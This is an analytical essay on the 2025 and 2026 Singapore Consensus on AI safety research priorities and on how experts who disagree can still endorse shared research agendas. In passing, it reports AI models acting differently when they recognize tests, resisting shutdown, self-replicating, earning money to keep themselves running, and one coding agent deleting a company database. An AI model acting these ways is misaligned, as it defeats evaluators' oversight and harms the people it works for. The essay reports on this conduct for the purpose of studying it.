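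The question of how to order the priorities came up again after the 2025 consensus. Concordia AI, Safe AI Forum and the Singapore AI Safety Hub announced a later workshop, supported by IMDA. In the announcement, *Singapore Consensus on AI Safety Priorities*, they asked "which safety priorities matter most?" and promised a session on what the next edition should emphasize. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* calls some priorities critical and adds a fourth area.

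### The organizers' case and the press reaction

In their introduction to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, the organizers argue that people need to agree on valuable research areas to understand the full extent of the risks and how to tackle them. In her opening speech, Teo said that Singapore has long held high standards in aviation, health care and finance, but that the science of AI safety was still at an early stage, which made research critical. She also complained that important research often fails to reach policymakers, and hoped the meeting would help turn it into effective policy.

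Singapore had its own reasons for hosting. Teo acknowledged that the country might not produce the most advanced chips or models, and said that citizens everywhere would be affected by AI but have little say over who shapes it. A government in that position can gain from getting AI developers to talk to each other. *In Singapore, AI safety was never off the table* (Damazo-Santos, 2025) described the city-state as a "neutral hub" for work on safety.

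IMDA officials made a more practical argument in *Strengthening global AI Safety*, an article for the policy site of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). They wrote that a shared research agenda gives governments a common language and helps Southeast Asian countries coordinate their research and regulation. They called the Consensus a "living document" and a beginning. Regular revision makes sense in a field that changes this quickly. It may also make agreement easier, because a contributor who dislikes part of the text can hope to change it in the next edition.

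Teo had hoped the meeting would inform talks among governments, and on May 28 she chaired a closed-door discussion on advancing the science of AI safety. Ministers and senior officials from 18 countries and international organizations took part, according to her *Summary of the Asia Tech x Singapore (ATxSG) Government-to-Government Roundtable* (2025).

Some press coverage contrasted Singapore with the AI Action Summit in Paris that February, where the United States and the United Kingdom had declined to sign a joint declaration. *There is a global consensus for AI safety despite Paris Summit backlash* (Davies, 2025) quoted Tegmark as saying that Paris had left a "misimpression that people don't agree about AI safety". He argued that companies could share their safety concerns without giving away their "secret sauce", and that rival governments had a common interest in avoiding disaster. Xue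 called the document a promising sign at a time of geopolitical fragmentation.

The headline overstates what the meeting showed. Governments in Paris had to decide whether to sign a political declaration, while individuals in Singapore contributed to a list of technical research topics. The two events do not contradict each other, because an American researcher could support every item on that list while the American government kept refusing to sign declarations. The attendance was still notable given the rivalry between the United States and China. *AISN 54 OpenAI updates restructure plan* (2025), an issue of the AI Safety Newsletter, reported that the AI safety institutes of both countries took part.

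Journalists also added emphasis that the list lacks. The Decoder's *100 experts call for more research into the control of AI systems* presented the document mainly as a call for better oversight, though it also described the other areas and noted that the contributors had deliberately left out political questions. Davies summarized its purpose as keeping AI from becoming dangerous to humanity. Both readings are defensible, but a journalist more interested in mental health, jobs or inequality could have drawn a different headline from the section on field tests.

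## What did the 2026 edition change?

Researchers and officials met again in Singapore on May 18 and 19, 2026, to update the 2025 text. More than 100 people from 13 countries took part. As in 2025, the organizers circulated a draft and revised it over several rounds of comments. The resulting report, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, is dated July 2026. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) led the new edition and do not describe a vote.

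The second edition is an imperfect test of whether the agreement lasts. It updates the old text instead of starting again, so a topic may have survived only because nobody bothered to remove it. Additions, deletions and changes of wording are more informative, since someone had to make them.

### Who came back

The 2025 edition, led by Song, Xue and colleagues (2025), lists 113 people. Only 36 of them (32%) are among the 120 people listed in 2026, including the secretariat. All eight 2025 planners returned as members of a 14-person steering committee. Of the other 105 people, 28 (27%) returned.

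OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft had staff on both lists, but none of the five had the same person on both. Alibaba, Ant Group, ByteDance and Huawei appear only on the 2026 list. The new members of the steering committee include Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and Andrew Yao, who helped start the International Dialogues on AI Safety.

The turnover is mildly encouraging, because 84 newcomers put their names to a framework that others had designed. But the lists don't show whether the 77 people missing from the 2026 list still agree with the framework. They may have been busy, changed jobs or received no invitation. Asking everyone from 2025 to comment on the new text would have been a stronger test.

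### A fourth area for when prevention fails

The 2026 edition made societal resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from AI failures and misuse, a fourth area alongside risk assessment, development and control. Song and colleagues had covered it in a single paragraph at the end of the control area. Bengio and colleagues explain that the growing number of incidents had shown that prevention alone was not enough.

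Some of the new area was moved from the 2025 edition's "control" area, including the work on tracing AI-generated images, tracking computer chips and verifying the identity of AI agents. Other parts are new or much more specific than in 2025, including faster repairs to flawed software, screening of commercial orders for synthetic DNA, and reputation systems for AI agents that do business with each other.

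One new entry covers AI systems that developers use inside their own companies, often before anyone outside has seen them. By 2026 developers were using these systems to build new models and automate safety tests, so a company could lose track of how its own oversight worked. Bengio and colleagues want basic measurements of this change, such as how research work is divided between people and AI, and whether automated safety work keeps up with automated capabilities work. They also suggest secure ways for outside authorities to learn about internal systems that cross a regulatory threshold.

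### What became critical

Bengio and colleagues call three groups of priorities critical in light of the past year. The first is preventing misuse and limiting its damage. They report that new AI models had abruptly raised the number of real flaws found in some critical software by more than 1,000%. Several developers could no longer rule out a "high" risk that their models would help someone make a biological weapon. Sexual deepfakes had also spread, and 1.2 million children in 11 countries told researchers that someone had made such images of them within a year.

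The second group concerns open-weight models. On common benchmarks, these were 3 to 12 months behind the most advanced closed models. That gap limits what a careful company can achieve by itself. Suppose a company's closed model could help a novice attack a power grid, but its safeguards block every such request. If an open-weight model reaches the same level nine months later, attackers can download it and remove its safeguards. The company's safeguards therefore give the grid's operators nine months, which helps only if they use the time to fix the grid's software. This is also the practical reason for the new resilience area.

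Research on open-weight models had made some progress since the first edition. Bengio and colleagues report that the best methods for making a model "unlearn" dangerous knowledge withstand several hundred steps of further training, up from a few dozen for the safeguards in the 2025 edition, although the two figures come from different tests. They also cite an experiment in which researchers removed texts about biological hazards from a model's original training data. The model resisted relearning the material more than ten times as well as models that got their safeguards after training. The 2025 edition had described the evidence on filtering harmful data as mixed. The 2026 edition makes filtering a leading recommendation and no longer includes the idea of teaching models harmless falsehoods about dangerous subjects.

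The third group is testing and controlling AI systems that resist oversight. A major obstacle is evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognize a test and change its behavior. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of ordinary tasks but never when it recognizes a test. If it recognizes 80% of tests, evaluators will see misbehavior in only 1% of them (5% of the remaining 20%). They can't correct the figure unless they know how often the model recognized the test. Apollo Research, a safety laboratory, had this problem with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The model mentioned so frequently that it might be in a test that Apollo did not consider the results reliable evidence of alignment.

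The word "critical" narrows the list less than one might expect. For misuse alone, Bengio and colleagues refer readers to the entire development, control and resilience areas. They do not say which of the three groups should come first or what share of a budget each should get.

### Ten principles for AI agents

The 2026 edition also has a companion report on managing the risks of AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks with little human oversight. It sets out ten principles, grouped by stage:

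- **Design and development:** give an agent only the permissions its task requires (least privilege), make it possible to tell which agent acted and for whom (traceable identity), and keep records of what it did (auditability).
- **Testing and deployment:** test an agent before release to a standard that fits its autonomy (validated deployment), prepare it for attacks (adversarial resilience), and stop errors from spreading between agents (multi-agent stability).
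- **Operation and monitoring:** check behavior while the agent runs (runtime assurance), keep a way to stop it and undo its actions (interruptibility), make its reasoning understandable (legibility), and have people approve high-stakes decisions (human oversight).

The main report cites a July 2025 accident in which an AI coding agent wiped out a software company's database. The case shows how the principles work together. Under least privilege, an agent that only needed to read the database would not have had permission to delete it. If the task required deletions, under human oversight the agent would have had to ask someone first. Interruptibility would have required a way to restore the data, and auditability a log showing what went wrong.

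The principles came from comparing government guidance with developers' own documents and looking for recommendations that several sources had made independently. Least privilege had some of the broadest support. Agencies in Singapore, China and the United States had recommended it or something close to it, and OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and DeepSeek had described ways of restricting what an agent can access.

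The companion report goes further than a research agenda by advising developers and their customers on what to do now. Its evidence of agreement is also easier to check, since readers can look up the guidance behind each principle. However, least privilege was already a standard idea in computer security, so it was not a hard test of agreement. Bengio and colleagues call the findings exploratory and say that practices for groups of interacting agents are less mature.

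### Research sorted by hazard

The 2025 edition sorted research by what researchers do, such as testing a system or monitoring it. In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues keep that arrangement in the main report but add a four-page note that sorts the priorities by policy area. Each entry in the note begins with what is at stake, then lists the research that experts "judge most urgent".

| Policy area | What is at stake | Example of research |
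|---|---|---|
| Cyber misuse | Keeping defense ahead of offense | Faster repair of flaws in critical infrastructure |
| Biological and chemical security | Keeping weapons skills from novices | Studies of how much a model helps an attacker |
| Child safety and image-based abuse | Getting developers to adopt fairly mature methods | Shared filters for abusive training data |
| Mental health and consumer protection | Growing harm to users, especially vulnerable ones | Trials that start small, as in medicine |
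| AI agents in the economy | Unreliable agents that businesses hesitate to use | Defenses against hidden instructions that hijack an agent |
| Open-weight models | Risks that spread across borders and that nobody can recall | Tests of models that someone has retrained to do harm |
| Loss of control | Developers handing oversight to AI systems | Tests that work even if a model recognizes them |

This note put judgments about hazards back into a document that had mostly gone without them. The main report also contains forecasts. Bengio and colleagues write that a major AI-enabled biological attack "may be possible within months or years". They also report a broad expectation that hacking abilities like those of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, would spread and cause disruption within months. Song and colleagues had listed cyber and biological capabilities to test for but had made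 no forecasts of this kind.

These judgments are still less precise than the probabilities in the 2026 Delphi study. Someone who puts the chance of an attack at 1% and someone who puts it at 40% could both agree that an attack "may be possible." The note also does not rank the seven areas, so a minister who can fund only one new program has no ranking to use when choosing between protecting hospitals from hackers and protecting teenagers from harmful chatbots.

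The minister could avoid part of that choice by funding work that helps in several areas. Six of the seven entries refer to the main report's section on monitoring AI use across companies and society, and five refer to the section on evaluating AI systems.

But sorting by hazard also leaves out some research. The main report has 21 sections at its most detailed level, and the note refers to 16 of them. It omits the sections on honesty, mathematical guarantees of safety and interpretability. Interpretability could help with nearly every hazard in the table, which may be why it isn't listed under any one of them. A policymaker who read only the note could conclude that interpretability had lost support, although it is still in the main report.

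The choice of areas is a judgment too. Child safety has an entry of its own, while job losses and discrimination do not.

### The two texts on loss of control

The sections on assessing loss of control share many sentences, so the differences are easy to find:

| Point | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | AI systems operate outside human control, with no clear path to regaining it | The same |
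| How it could happen | People give up control, or AI systems undermine it | Adds people deliberately releasing highly autonomous systems, and a gradual loss of human influence over institutions |
| Abilities of current systems | Insufficient for loss of control | The same |
| Evidence | Some systems use limited abilities to undermine control, for example to avoid replacement | Adds experiments on self-replication and resistance to shutdown |
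| Expert opinion | Ranges from "implausible" to "likely" | No statement |
| What should follow | Better methods, to obtain "more evidence and consensus" | Measurement of specific abilities, and guardrails against autonomous agents online |

Bengio and colleagues say the new experiments provide early evidence about particular abilities, such as a system copying itself to another computer, but do not show that current systems could cause a full loss of control. They also describe assessing this risk as more prediction than empirical science.

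The tone is more urgent elsewhere in the same section. Bengio and colleagues point to projects such as Conway and Moltbook, in which AI agents acted with considerable independence and earned cryptocurrency to keep themselves running. They write of "credible fears in the scientific community" that some AI systems may soon behave like an invasive species in cyberspace, and call preparing for this a pressing research priority. The 2025 edition had no comparable warning.

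The 2025 passage on expert disagreement does not reappear elsewhere in the 2026 main report. The closest substitutes are two research questions, one in the control area about "the likelihood and imminence of loss-of-control risks" and one in the resilience area about how plausible an unmanageable "intelligence explosion" is. Both questions imply uncertainty, but neither mentions that some experts had called loss of control implausible.

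In late 2025 the Delphi experts were still divided over AI systems that pursue their own goals, so the deletion doesn't show that they had come to agree. Bengio and colleagues give no reason for the deletion. The old passage quoted the first International AI Safety Report, which had a new edition by 2026, and they may have left the description of expert opinion to that report.

Someone who reads only the 2026 edition will learn about the fear of invasive AI agents but not about the experts who doubt that loss of control is coming. One sentence on the current range of opinion would have made the case for research on the question easier to judge.

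### Did the agreement get firmer or wider?

One reading of these changes is that evidence made the agreement firmer. This reading best fits the changes on misuse and open-weight models. Between the two meetings, dangers that researchers had already discussed became real incidents, and the agenda became more specific in response. The new emphasis on filtering training data followed an experimental result. People could accept these changes without adopting any particular theory about superintelligence.

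The 2026 edition also removed topics, which suggests its writers were not only trying to please everyone. The 2025 entries on corrigibility (how to build AI systems that let people correct them or shut them down) and agent foundations (the mathematical theory of how an ideal agent would reason) are gone. Systems with mathematical guarantees of safety had their own section in 2025 and now share a short one on verification, where Bengio and colleagues call current methods impractical for the most advanced AI. Bengio, Russell and Tegmark, who back this approach, did not simply protect their own project, though they were still on the steering committee.

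The other reading is that the agreement expanded to include everyone's concerns. The text before the references grew from 32 pages to 52, not counting the companion report. Child protection advocates, biosecurity specialists and people worried about runaway AI can each find an entry in the policy note, and nobody had to give up an area to make room for another.

Some new passages also state an objection next to the research it applies to. The entry on designing AI for people with different values now warns of "pluralism washing", a familiar worry in AI ethics that technical fixes will distract from bias and unequal power. The section on highly capable systems warns that methods for overseeing them could also help companies build systems too powerful for people to monitor. These warnings make the document more candid, but they also let supporters and critics of a research program accept the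 same entry without settling whether the program deserves more money.

The deletions may also have narrowed the agreement in one respect. Corrigibility has long been a specialty of Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Malo Bourgon of the institute contributed to the 2025 edition, but nobody from it is on the 2026 list. It is unclear whether the institute's absence led to the deletion of corrigibility, followed from it or was unrelated. The companion report still covers the practical side of the subject under interruptibility, which calls for off switches that an agent cannot disable.

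The first reading is more convincing for misuse and open-weight models, and the second for loss of control. In the misuse sections, new evidence changed what the contributors recommended. The loss-of-control section judged current systems the same way as before, but its warnings grew stronger and it no longer mentioned the doubters. There are no votes from either year, and few people contributed to both editions, so it is impossible to say how many contributors changed their views.

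Bengio and colleagues acknowledge a different disagreement from the one in the 2025 edition. Their conclusion reports "a high level of agreement among the contributors on priorities", but adds that not all contributors agree on how best to prioritize the research. Both statements can be true if the contributors agreed on what belongs on the list but not on what should come first.

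## Why can experts who disagree about the risks support the same research?

Legal scholars and philosophers studied partial agreements decades before the Singapore meetings. Their work helps explain why people with opposed views of AI risk can endorse the same research, and when that agreement is likely to break down.

### Agreeing on a result without agreeing on the reasons

An incompletely theorized agreement is an agreement on a practical step among people who do not agree on the reasons for it. In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (1995) described how people in legal disputes reach one by agreeing on a result and a narrow explanation for it, without trying to settle the deeper principles.

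Suppose three judges have to decide whether a public school may suspend a student for wearing a political badge. One judge values free speech because people should run their own lives, another because democracy needs open debate, and a third because officials are bad at choosing which opinions to allow. All three can rule for the student because the badge disrupted no lessons, even if they never agree on why speech deserves protection.

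People who disagree about an abstract question can often make progress by moving to a more specific one. Two researchers who cannot agree on whether AI threatens humanity may still agree that a safety test should work even if the AI model recognizes it as a test. They only need to accept that a test a model can game is of little use to anyone.

People can also agree on an abstraction while disagreeing about particular cases, as Sunstein (2007) pointed out in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law*. People writing a constitution can all accept "freedom of speech" while disagreeing about what it covers. The 2015 open letter on "robust and beneficial" AI was mostly an agreement of this sort. The entries in the Singapore Consensus are more specific but still much broader than a court ruling. The judges decide what happens to one student, whereas "better tests of dangerous capabilities"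 could describe hundreds of projects. Two contributors could endorse that entry and then disagree about nearly every grant application that fits it.

### A more demanding kind of agreement

In *The Idea of an Overlapping Consensus*, the philosopher John Rawls (1987) asked how a democracy can stay stable for generations when its citizens hold conflicting religions and philosophies. His answer was an overlapping consensus, in which citizens share principles of justice for their main political and social institutions, and each supports those principles for reasons drawn from their own religion or philosophy.

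In Rawls's model case, three people accept the same principles for different reasons. A religious believer accepts them because their faith teaches toleration. A follower of Immanuel Kant or John Stuart Mill derives them from a liberal moral philosophy. The third person doesn't derive the principles from any wider doctrine, but thinks the political values they express normally outweigh whatever conflicts with them. Rawls compared the shared principles to theorems that people can reach from different premises.

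Sunstein's judges could agree on one case and disagree on the next. Rawls instead wanted agreement on general principles, which people would accept on moral grounds and keep accepting as circumstances changed. He contrasted this with a *modus vivendi*, an arrangement that each side keeps only while doing so serves its interests. His example was sixteenth-century religious toleration. Catholics and Protestants both believed that a ruler should uphold the true religion and suppress heresy, so either side would have abandoned toleration once it became dominant.

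This suggests that we can test any agreement by considering whether its supporters would still back it if their side became powerful enough to do without the others. For a list of research priorities, this means considering which items each contributor would keep if they controlled the whole budget.

The Singapore contributors probably had different kinds of reasons for taking part, though nobody has asked them. A scientist who wants AI to hurt fewer people has a moral reason that does not depend on what competitors do. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* also argues that cooperation often serves every party at "little to no competitive cost", which is closer to the reasoning behind a treaty. A company that shares safety findings for that reason may stop when sharing starts to put it at a competitive disadvantage.

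Rawls also advised people who want a consensus to assert as little as possible about disputed philosophical questions, and to word what they must assert in the least controversial way. The 2025 edition does something similar when it defines alignment by a system's behavior, without reference to its goals.

Rawls thought that agreement on principles was useless unless people also agreed on how to judge from the evidence whether their institutions followed those principles. The same problem arises in AI safety when two experts both support research on deceptive models but disagree about whether deception in a laboratory predicts anything about ordinary use. Bengio and colleagues recommend that evaluation reports record the version of the system, the task, the criteria for success and the assumptions that connect the observed behavior to a real risk. The two experts could then at least see which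 assumption they disagree about.

### When to set a dispute aside

In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) proposed using incompletely theorized agreements in AI policy. They hoped to bring together people who worry about near-term problems, such as biased algorithms, and people who worry about much more advanced systems. Their definition of policy includes the research agendas behind it, so the proposal also fits the Singapore Consensus.

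They gave two conditions for setting a dispute aside. One is that the dispute looks intractable, either because no decisive answer is likely soon or because people lack the time and capacity to work through it. The other is that the two sides share an urgent practical problem.

People who disagree about the risks of AI can support the same norm of caution in publishing research. Some want researchers to think about misuse before they publish because criminals could exploit the results or abuse vulnerable people. Others are more concerned about what could happen if developers of very advanced systems publish everything.

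Stix and Maas expected a united community to have more influence on policy. They pointed to the scientists who opposed anti-ballistic missile systems in the 1950s and 1960s. These scientists largely agreed on concrete goals, built links with policymakers and Soviet colleagues, and contributed to the 1972 treaty limiting such systems. Nanotechnology researchers, by contrast, quarreled in public in the early 2000s, and Stix and Maas think they missed a chance to involve politicians in developing the technology responsibly. These cases illustrate the argument, but a few chosen examples cannot show that united communities usually get the policies they want.

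The dispute about loss of control seems to meet the intractability condition, at least for now. After three rounds of discussion, the Delphi experts still disagreed widely about the probability of catastrophe. As for urgency, Bengio and colleagues write that better evaluations of dangerous capabilities may be critical within several months.

Urgency is easier to dispute. Stix and Maas acknowledged that others might reject either of their proposal's assumptions, that AI issues are urgent and that the underlying debates are hard to resolve. Someone who considers loss of control implausible will not see an urgent need to prepare for it, but may still want better evaluations soon because hackers are already using AI. It therefore makes more sense to apply the two conditions to each research priority than to the whole list.

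### Sharing a tool without sharing its meaning

A research program can require people with different aims to work together for years. In *Institutional Ecology, 'Translations' and Boundary Objects*, Star and Griesemer (1989) studied how this happened at the Museum of Vertebrate Zoology in Berkeley, California, between 1907 and 1939. The museum depended on its director, its main patron, university administrators, and amateur collectors and trappers. They each had different concerns, according to *Boundary Objects*, an online introduction to the idea.

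Star and Griesemer concluded that standardized methods and what they called boundary objects made the cooperation possible. A boundary object is flexible enough for each group to use in its own way but stable enough for all to recognize it as the same thing. For example, a labeled animal skin could be scientific evidence to a zoologist and a sale to a trapper. The zoologist and the trapper did not have to agree on why the skin mattered, as long as the label was filled in properly.

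They distinguished four types of boundary object, and two have close counterparts in the Singapore Consensus. A shared database of AI incidents would be a repository, a collection that different groups search for their own purposes. An evaluation report with fixed headings would be a standardized form. The third type, the ideal type, is a simplified description that fits no single case exactly. The fourth is the coincident boundary, an outline that groups share but fill in differently. The phrase "technical AI safety research" is arguably a coincident boundary, since people can accept it as the scope of a document while picturing different research.

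Tests that a model cannot distinguish from ordinary use could also become boundary objects. A researcher who studies discrimination might worry about a hiring tool that treats applicants fairly when it detects an audit's made-up résumés but otherwise rejects qualified women. A researcher who studies loss of control might worry about a model that follows instructions only when it detects signs of monitoring. Both need methods for disguising tests, which they could develop together.

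They might still interpret the results differently. Suppose a model behaves well in 97 of 100 disguised tests. The discrimination researcher might calculate that a 3% failure rate would affect 30,000 out of a million applicants. The loss-of-control researcher might think that one failure is enough to cause a disaster, while the company might call 97% a pass. Sunstein's judges at least agree on what they have decided, whereas people who share a boundary object may not discover that they disagree about its purpose until they have to act on a result.

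### Two experts and three projects

This example uses invented numbers to show how far experts who disagree about risks can agree on a list of research priorities. Experts A and B each divide 100 units of expected harm between loss of control and discrimination. A assigns 80 units to loss of control and 20 to discrimination, while B assigns 10 to loss of control and 90 to discrimination.

They are considering three projects that cost the same, and they agree on what each would achieve. Evaluation research would remove 10% of each harm. Oversight research, which studies how people can supervise very capable systems, would remove 15% of the harm from loss of control. Bias audits would remove 12% of the harm from discrimination.

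Each expert scores a project by multiplying the harm they expect from each risk by the share the project would remove, then adding the results. For A, evaluation research removes 10% of 80 and 10% of 20, or 8 + 2 = 10 units. For B, it removes 1 + 9 = 10 units.

| Project | Harm removed, according to A | Harm removed, according to B |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation research | 10 | 10 |
| Oversight research | 12 | 1.5 |
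| Bias audits | 2.4 | 10.8 |

Both experts think all three projects would help, so both can sincerely endorse an unordered list of them. But A would rank oversight research first, and B would rank bias audits first. Both would rank evaluation research second, which fits survey evidence that it attracts the widest agreement among real experts.

Their endorsement also depends on how much harm a project must remove to get on the list. If the minimum is 2 units, B will strike out oversight research. If it is 3 units, A will also strike out bias audits, leaving only evaluation research. The Singapore texts set no such minimum.

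#### Money for one project

A would spend the budget on oversight research, and B would spend it on bias audits. If they share the budget and each votes for their favorite, the vote is tied.

They could toss a coin between the two favorites. A would then expect 7.2 units, halfway between 12 and 2.4, and B would expect 6.15, halfway between 1.5 and 10.8. Both would do better with evaluation research, which gives each of them 10 units for certain. Neither would have chosen it alone, since A gets 2 units less than from A's own favorite and B gets 0.8 less, but both have a good reason to settle on it.

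The compromise depends on how well evaluation research works. If it removed only 7% of both harms, both experts would still rank it second, but A would prefer the coin toss to this compromise. If it removed more than 12%, both would rank it first and wouldn't need to compromise.

#### Money for two projects

With money for two projects, and assuming that their effects add up, the experts can choose among three pairs.

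| Pair of projects | Harm removed, according to A | Harm removed, according to B |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation and oversight | 22 | 11.5 |
| Evaluation and bias audits | 12.4 | 20.8 |
| Oversight and bias audits | 14.4 | 12.3 |

Both experts' preferred pairs include evaluation research, so they can agree to fund it. They disagree only about the other project. Both do better if they fund evaluation research and toss a coin to choose the other project than if each gets their favorite. With the coin toss, A expects 17.2 units instead of 14.4, and B expects 16.15 instead of 12.3.

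Rawls's test gives different results for different projects. If either expert took over a budget for two projects, evaluation research would keep its funding, but A would cut bias audits and B would cut oversight research. Even evaluation research would fail the test if there were money for only one project, while a budget for all three would leave the experts nothing to argue about. How much they seem to agree on the same list can therefore depend on the funder's budget.

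In real disputes, experts also disagree about what research would achieve. Someone who believes that oversight research mainly helps companies build more dangerous systems would score it negatively and have a reason to keep it off the list.

The two experts' units aren't interchangeable either, because each expert divided their own total into 100 units, and A may expect far more harm overall than B does. Choosing the project with the highest combined score would therefore be a mistake. The coin-toss comparison avoids this mistake because it compares each expert's score only with that expert's other scores.

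### Three ways the agreement could go wrong

Stix and Maas warned that an incompletely theorized agreement can be brittle, can cut short a needed debate, and can hide disagreement behind vague words. All three warnings apply to parts of the Singapore Consensus.

#### Brittleness

People who skip their underlying disagreement may not know where their practical agreement ends. It can then break down when the technology changes.

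One 2026 entry, for example, is about making open-weight models "unlearn" dangerous capabilities so thoroughly that nobody can easily train them back in. Someone who favors publishing powerful models can support this research because it might make publication safe, while someone who opposes publication can support it because other developers will publish their models anyway. If researchers make a model resist 5,000 steps of harmful retraining, far more than the best current methods achieve, the person who favors publication may consider the model ready for release, but the opponent may point out that an attacker can run 10,000 steps.

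If experts who agreed on the research later stop agreeing, both sides can still use its findings, and contributors to a later edition can work out what they still agree on. This argument is persuasive for a project that produces a method or a measurement, but weaker for work that requires continued cooperation. A shared system for reporting AI incidents, for example, loses much of its value if a large company stops reporting.

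#### A debate cut short

Stix and Maas called incompletely theorized agreements a "stopgap". If two groups rush to agree on one policy, they may never have the conversation that would have led both to prefer a different policy.

One of the 2026 priorities is to verify that AI systems used to supervise other AI systems are trustworthy. Developers already use AI this way, so the research is useful both to people who think such supervision can become reliable and to people who think it is reckless. But research on improving AI supervisors does not address whether developers should rely on them. After a longer discussion, both groups might have preferred a rule that reserves certain safety checks for people. Bengio and colleagues exclude policy research from the main report, so they do not compare such a rule with research on AI supervisors.

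Experts can support the same research and keep arguing about the risks, as Etzioni and Russell did about superintelligence after signing the 2015 open letter. The research would also help regulators who want to reserve some checks for people, because they would need to know where AI supervisors fail. These findings might not change anyone's view of the larger risk.

The reply is stronger for the experts than for their readers. Etzioni and Russell knew what they disagreed about, but a minister who receives only a list of research priorities may not realize that some of its supporters would rather restrict the practice the research is meant to improve.

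#### Words that only look like agreement

Finally, Stix and Maas warned against agreeing on vague principles. They contrasted the statement that developers should "ensure responsible AI development", which almost anyone can accept, with a certification scheme that specifies safety tests, which people can put into practice. They called agreement on vague principles a "worst-of-both-worlds scenario", because people stop examining their differences and still have no policy.

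The entry on risk thresholds is open to this criticism. Bengio and colleagues call for practical thresholds that determine when a model's capabilities pose "unacceptable levels of risks". Suppose one contributor thinks a model is unacceptable if it raises novices' success at planning a dangerous laboratory procedure by 5 percentage points, while another would tolerate an increase of 30 points. Both could endorse the entry but disagree about whether to release a model that raises success by 15 points. To choose a threshold, they would have to compare the possible harm with the benefits of release, which requires the judgments about likelihood and severity that they avoided by not ranking the risks.

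The decision can also be expensive, since Bengio and colleagues note that risk assessments determine whether companies can deploy systems costing billions of dollars. They also report that some AI companies have revised their safety frameworks when models crossed earlier thresholds or new regulations took effect. A revision can be an improvement, but it shows that agreeing to have a threshold does not settle what happens when a model reaches it.

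A defender of the Singapore Consensus could reply that many of its entries are much more specific. A funder could tell whether a grant application proposed research on screening commercial DNA orders or filtering sexual abuse material out of training data. Even for thresholds, researchers can start work before anyone has chosen a number, because the contributor who would act at 5 points and the one who would act at 30 both need an accurate measurement.

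That is close to the remedy Stix and Maas recommended, tying agreements to concrete and actionable goals. It works for measuring risk but not for defining "unacceptable", because the two contributors could measure risk perfectly and still not know how much of it other people should have to bear.

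## Do experts still agree when they are asked to rank the research?

The Singapore Consensus did not require its contributors to rank its topics. Other groups have asked experts for scores that can be used to rank them. Their results suggest that experts agree fairly well on testing and monitoring AI systems, but much less on how to build safe ones.

### The 2025 survey

In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) divided technical research on AI reliability and security into 105 areas, such as tests of hacking ability and the security of data centers. They invited 515 researchers, most of whom had published on these subjects, to rate the areas, and 53 did. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, published the results in May 2025. The last answers came in on March 4, before the Singapore meeting in April, so the respondents were not repeating the Consensus.

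O'Brien and colleagues encouraged people to rate only areas they knew. Respondents said how far they agreed with two statements about each area, from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"):

- **Importance:** solving the area's main problems and putting the solutions into practice would "significantly reduce the risk of severe harm" from AI. Severe harm meant the loss of more than 100 lives or an economic impact of more than $10 billion.
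- **Tractability:** spending about $10 million more on the area within two years would bring "significant, measurable advancements" on its underlying challenges.

Multiplying the two averages gave each area a "promise" score of up to 25. These five areas came first:

| Research area | Importance (raters) | Tractability (raters) | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting which new abilities models gain as they grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
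| Tests of help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
| Tests for deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
| Oversight and monitoring of AI agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
| Tests of hacking ability | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 19.13 |

The top-ranked area's position is based on three ratings of importance and four of tractability. If one of the three people had rated its importance 4 instead of 5, it would have dropped to third. If a fourth person had rated its importance 3, it would have tied for fourth. The survey collected 546 assessments, only about five per area, so similarly small changes could alter much of the ranking.

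Some lower-ranked areas have better support. The sixth-ranked area, finding harmful abilities that a model hides or that nobody has measured, averaged 4.38 for importance and 4.25 for tractability among 16 raters. Evaluation methodology, ranked 14th, averaged above 4 on both, with 14 ratings for importance and 15 for tractability.

O'Brien and colleagues also published a table of the 15 most promising areas, which they meant to limit to areas averaging at least 4 on both measures. Two of the 15 miss the cut-off for tractability: safety in interactions between AI agents (3.86) and the study of how language models reason (3.5). The table also omits two areas that meet both cut-offs: transparency and communication protocols, and pluralistic value alignment (designing AI for people whose values differ). It appears to simply list the 15 areas with the highest promise scores. The error is small,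 but a funder who used the table as a shortlist would overlook two areas that qualify.

### Where the respondents agreed and disagreed

An appendix to the survey measures disagreement by variance, which is based on the squared distance of each rating from the average. The variance is 0 if everyone gives the same rating and about 4 if half the raters choose 1 and half choose 5. Each figure below is the average of the variances for importance and tractability.

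| Strongest agreement | Variance | Strongest disagreement | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding hidden or unmeasured abilities | 0.29 | Verifiable and robust AI architectures | 2.80 |
| Security of systems with several AI agents | 0.34 | Analysis of features and circuits inside models | 2.56 |
| Checking and applying interpretability methods | 0.44 | Data center security | 2.21 |
| Evaluation methodology | 0.45 | Limiting models' ability to do harmful tasks | 2.00 |
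| Oversight and monitoring of AI agents | 0.47 | Tamper-proofing | 1.95 |

The published averages and variances are precise enough to reconstruct some of the answers. On the tractability of finding hidden abilities, 12 of the 16 raters must have chosen 4 and the other four 5. Raters were more divided on the importance of verifiable architectures. Seven or eight of the 12 chose 5, three or four chose 1 or 2, nobody chose 3, and at most two chose 4, so the average of 3.92 does not reflect widespread mild approval.

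The 2025 Singapore Consensus lists systems with mathematical guarantees of safety, which are a type of verifiable architecture. In this small sample, most of the people who knew about verifiable architectures were enthusiastic, but a sizable minority saw little value in them. Both groups could have accepted the topic on an unranked list.

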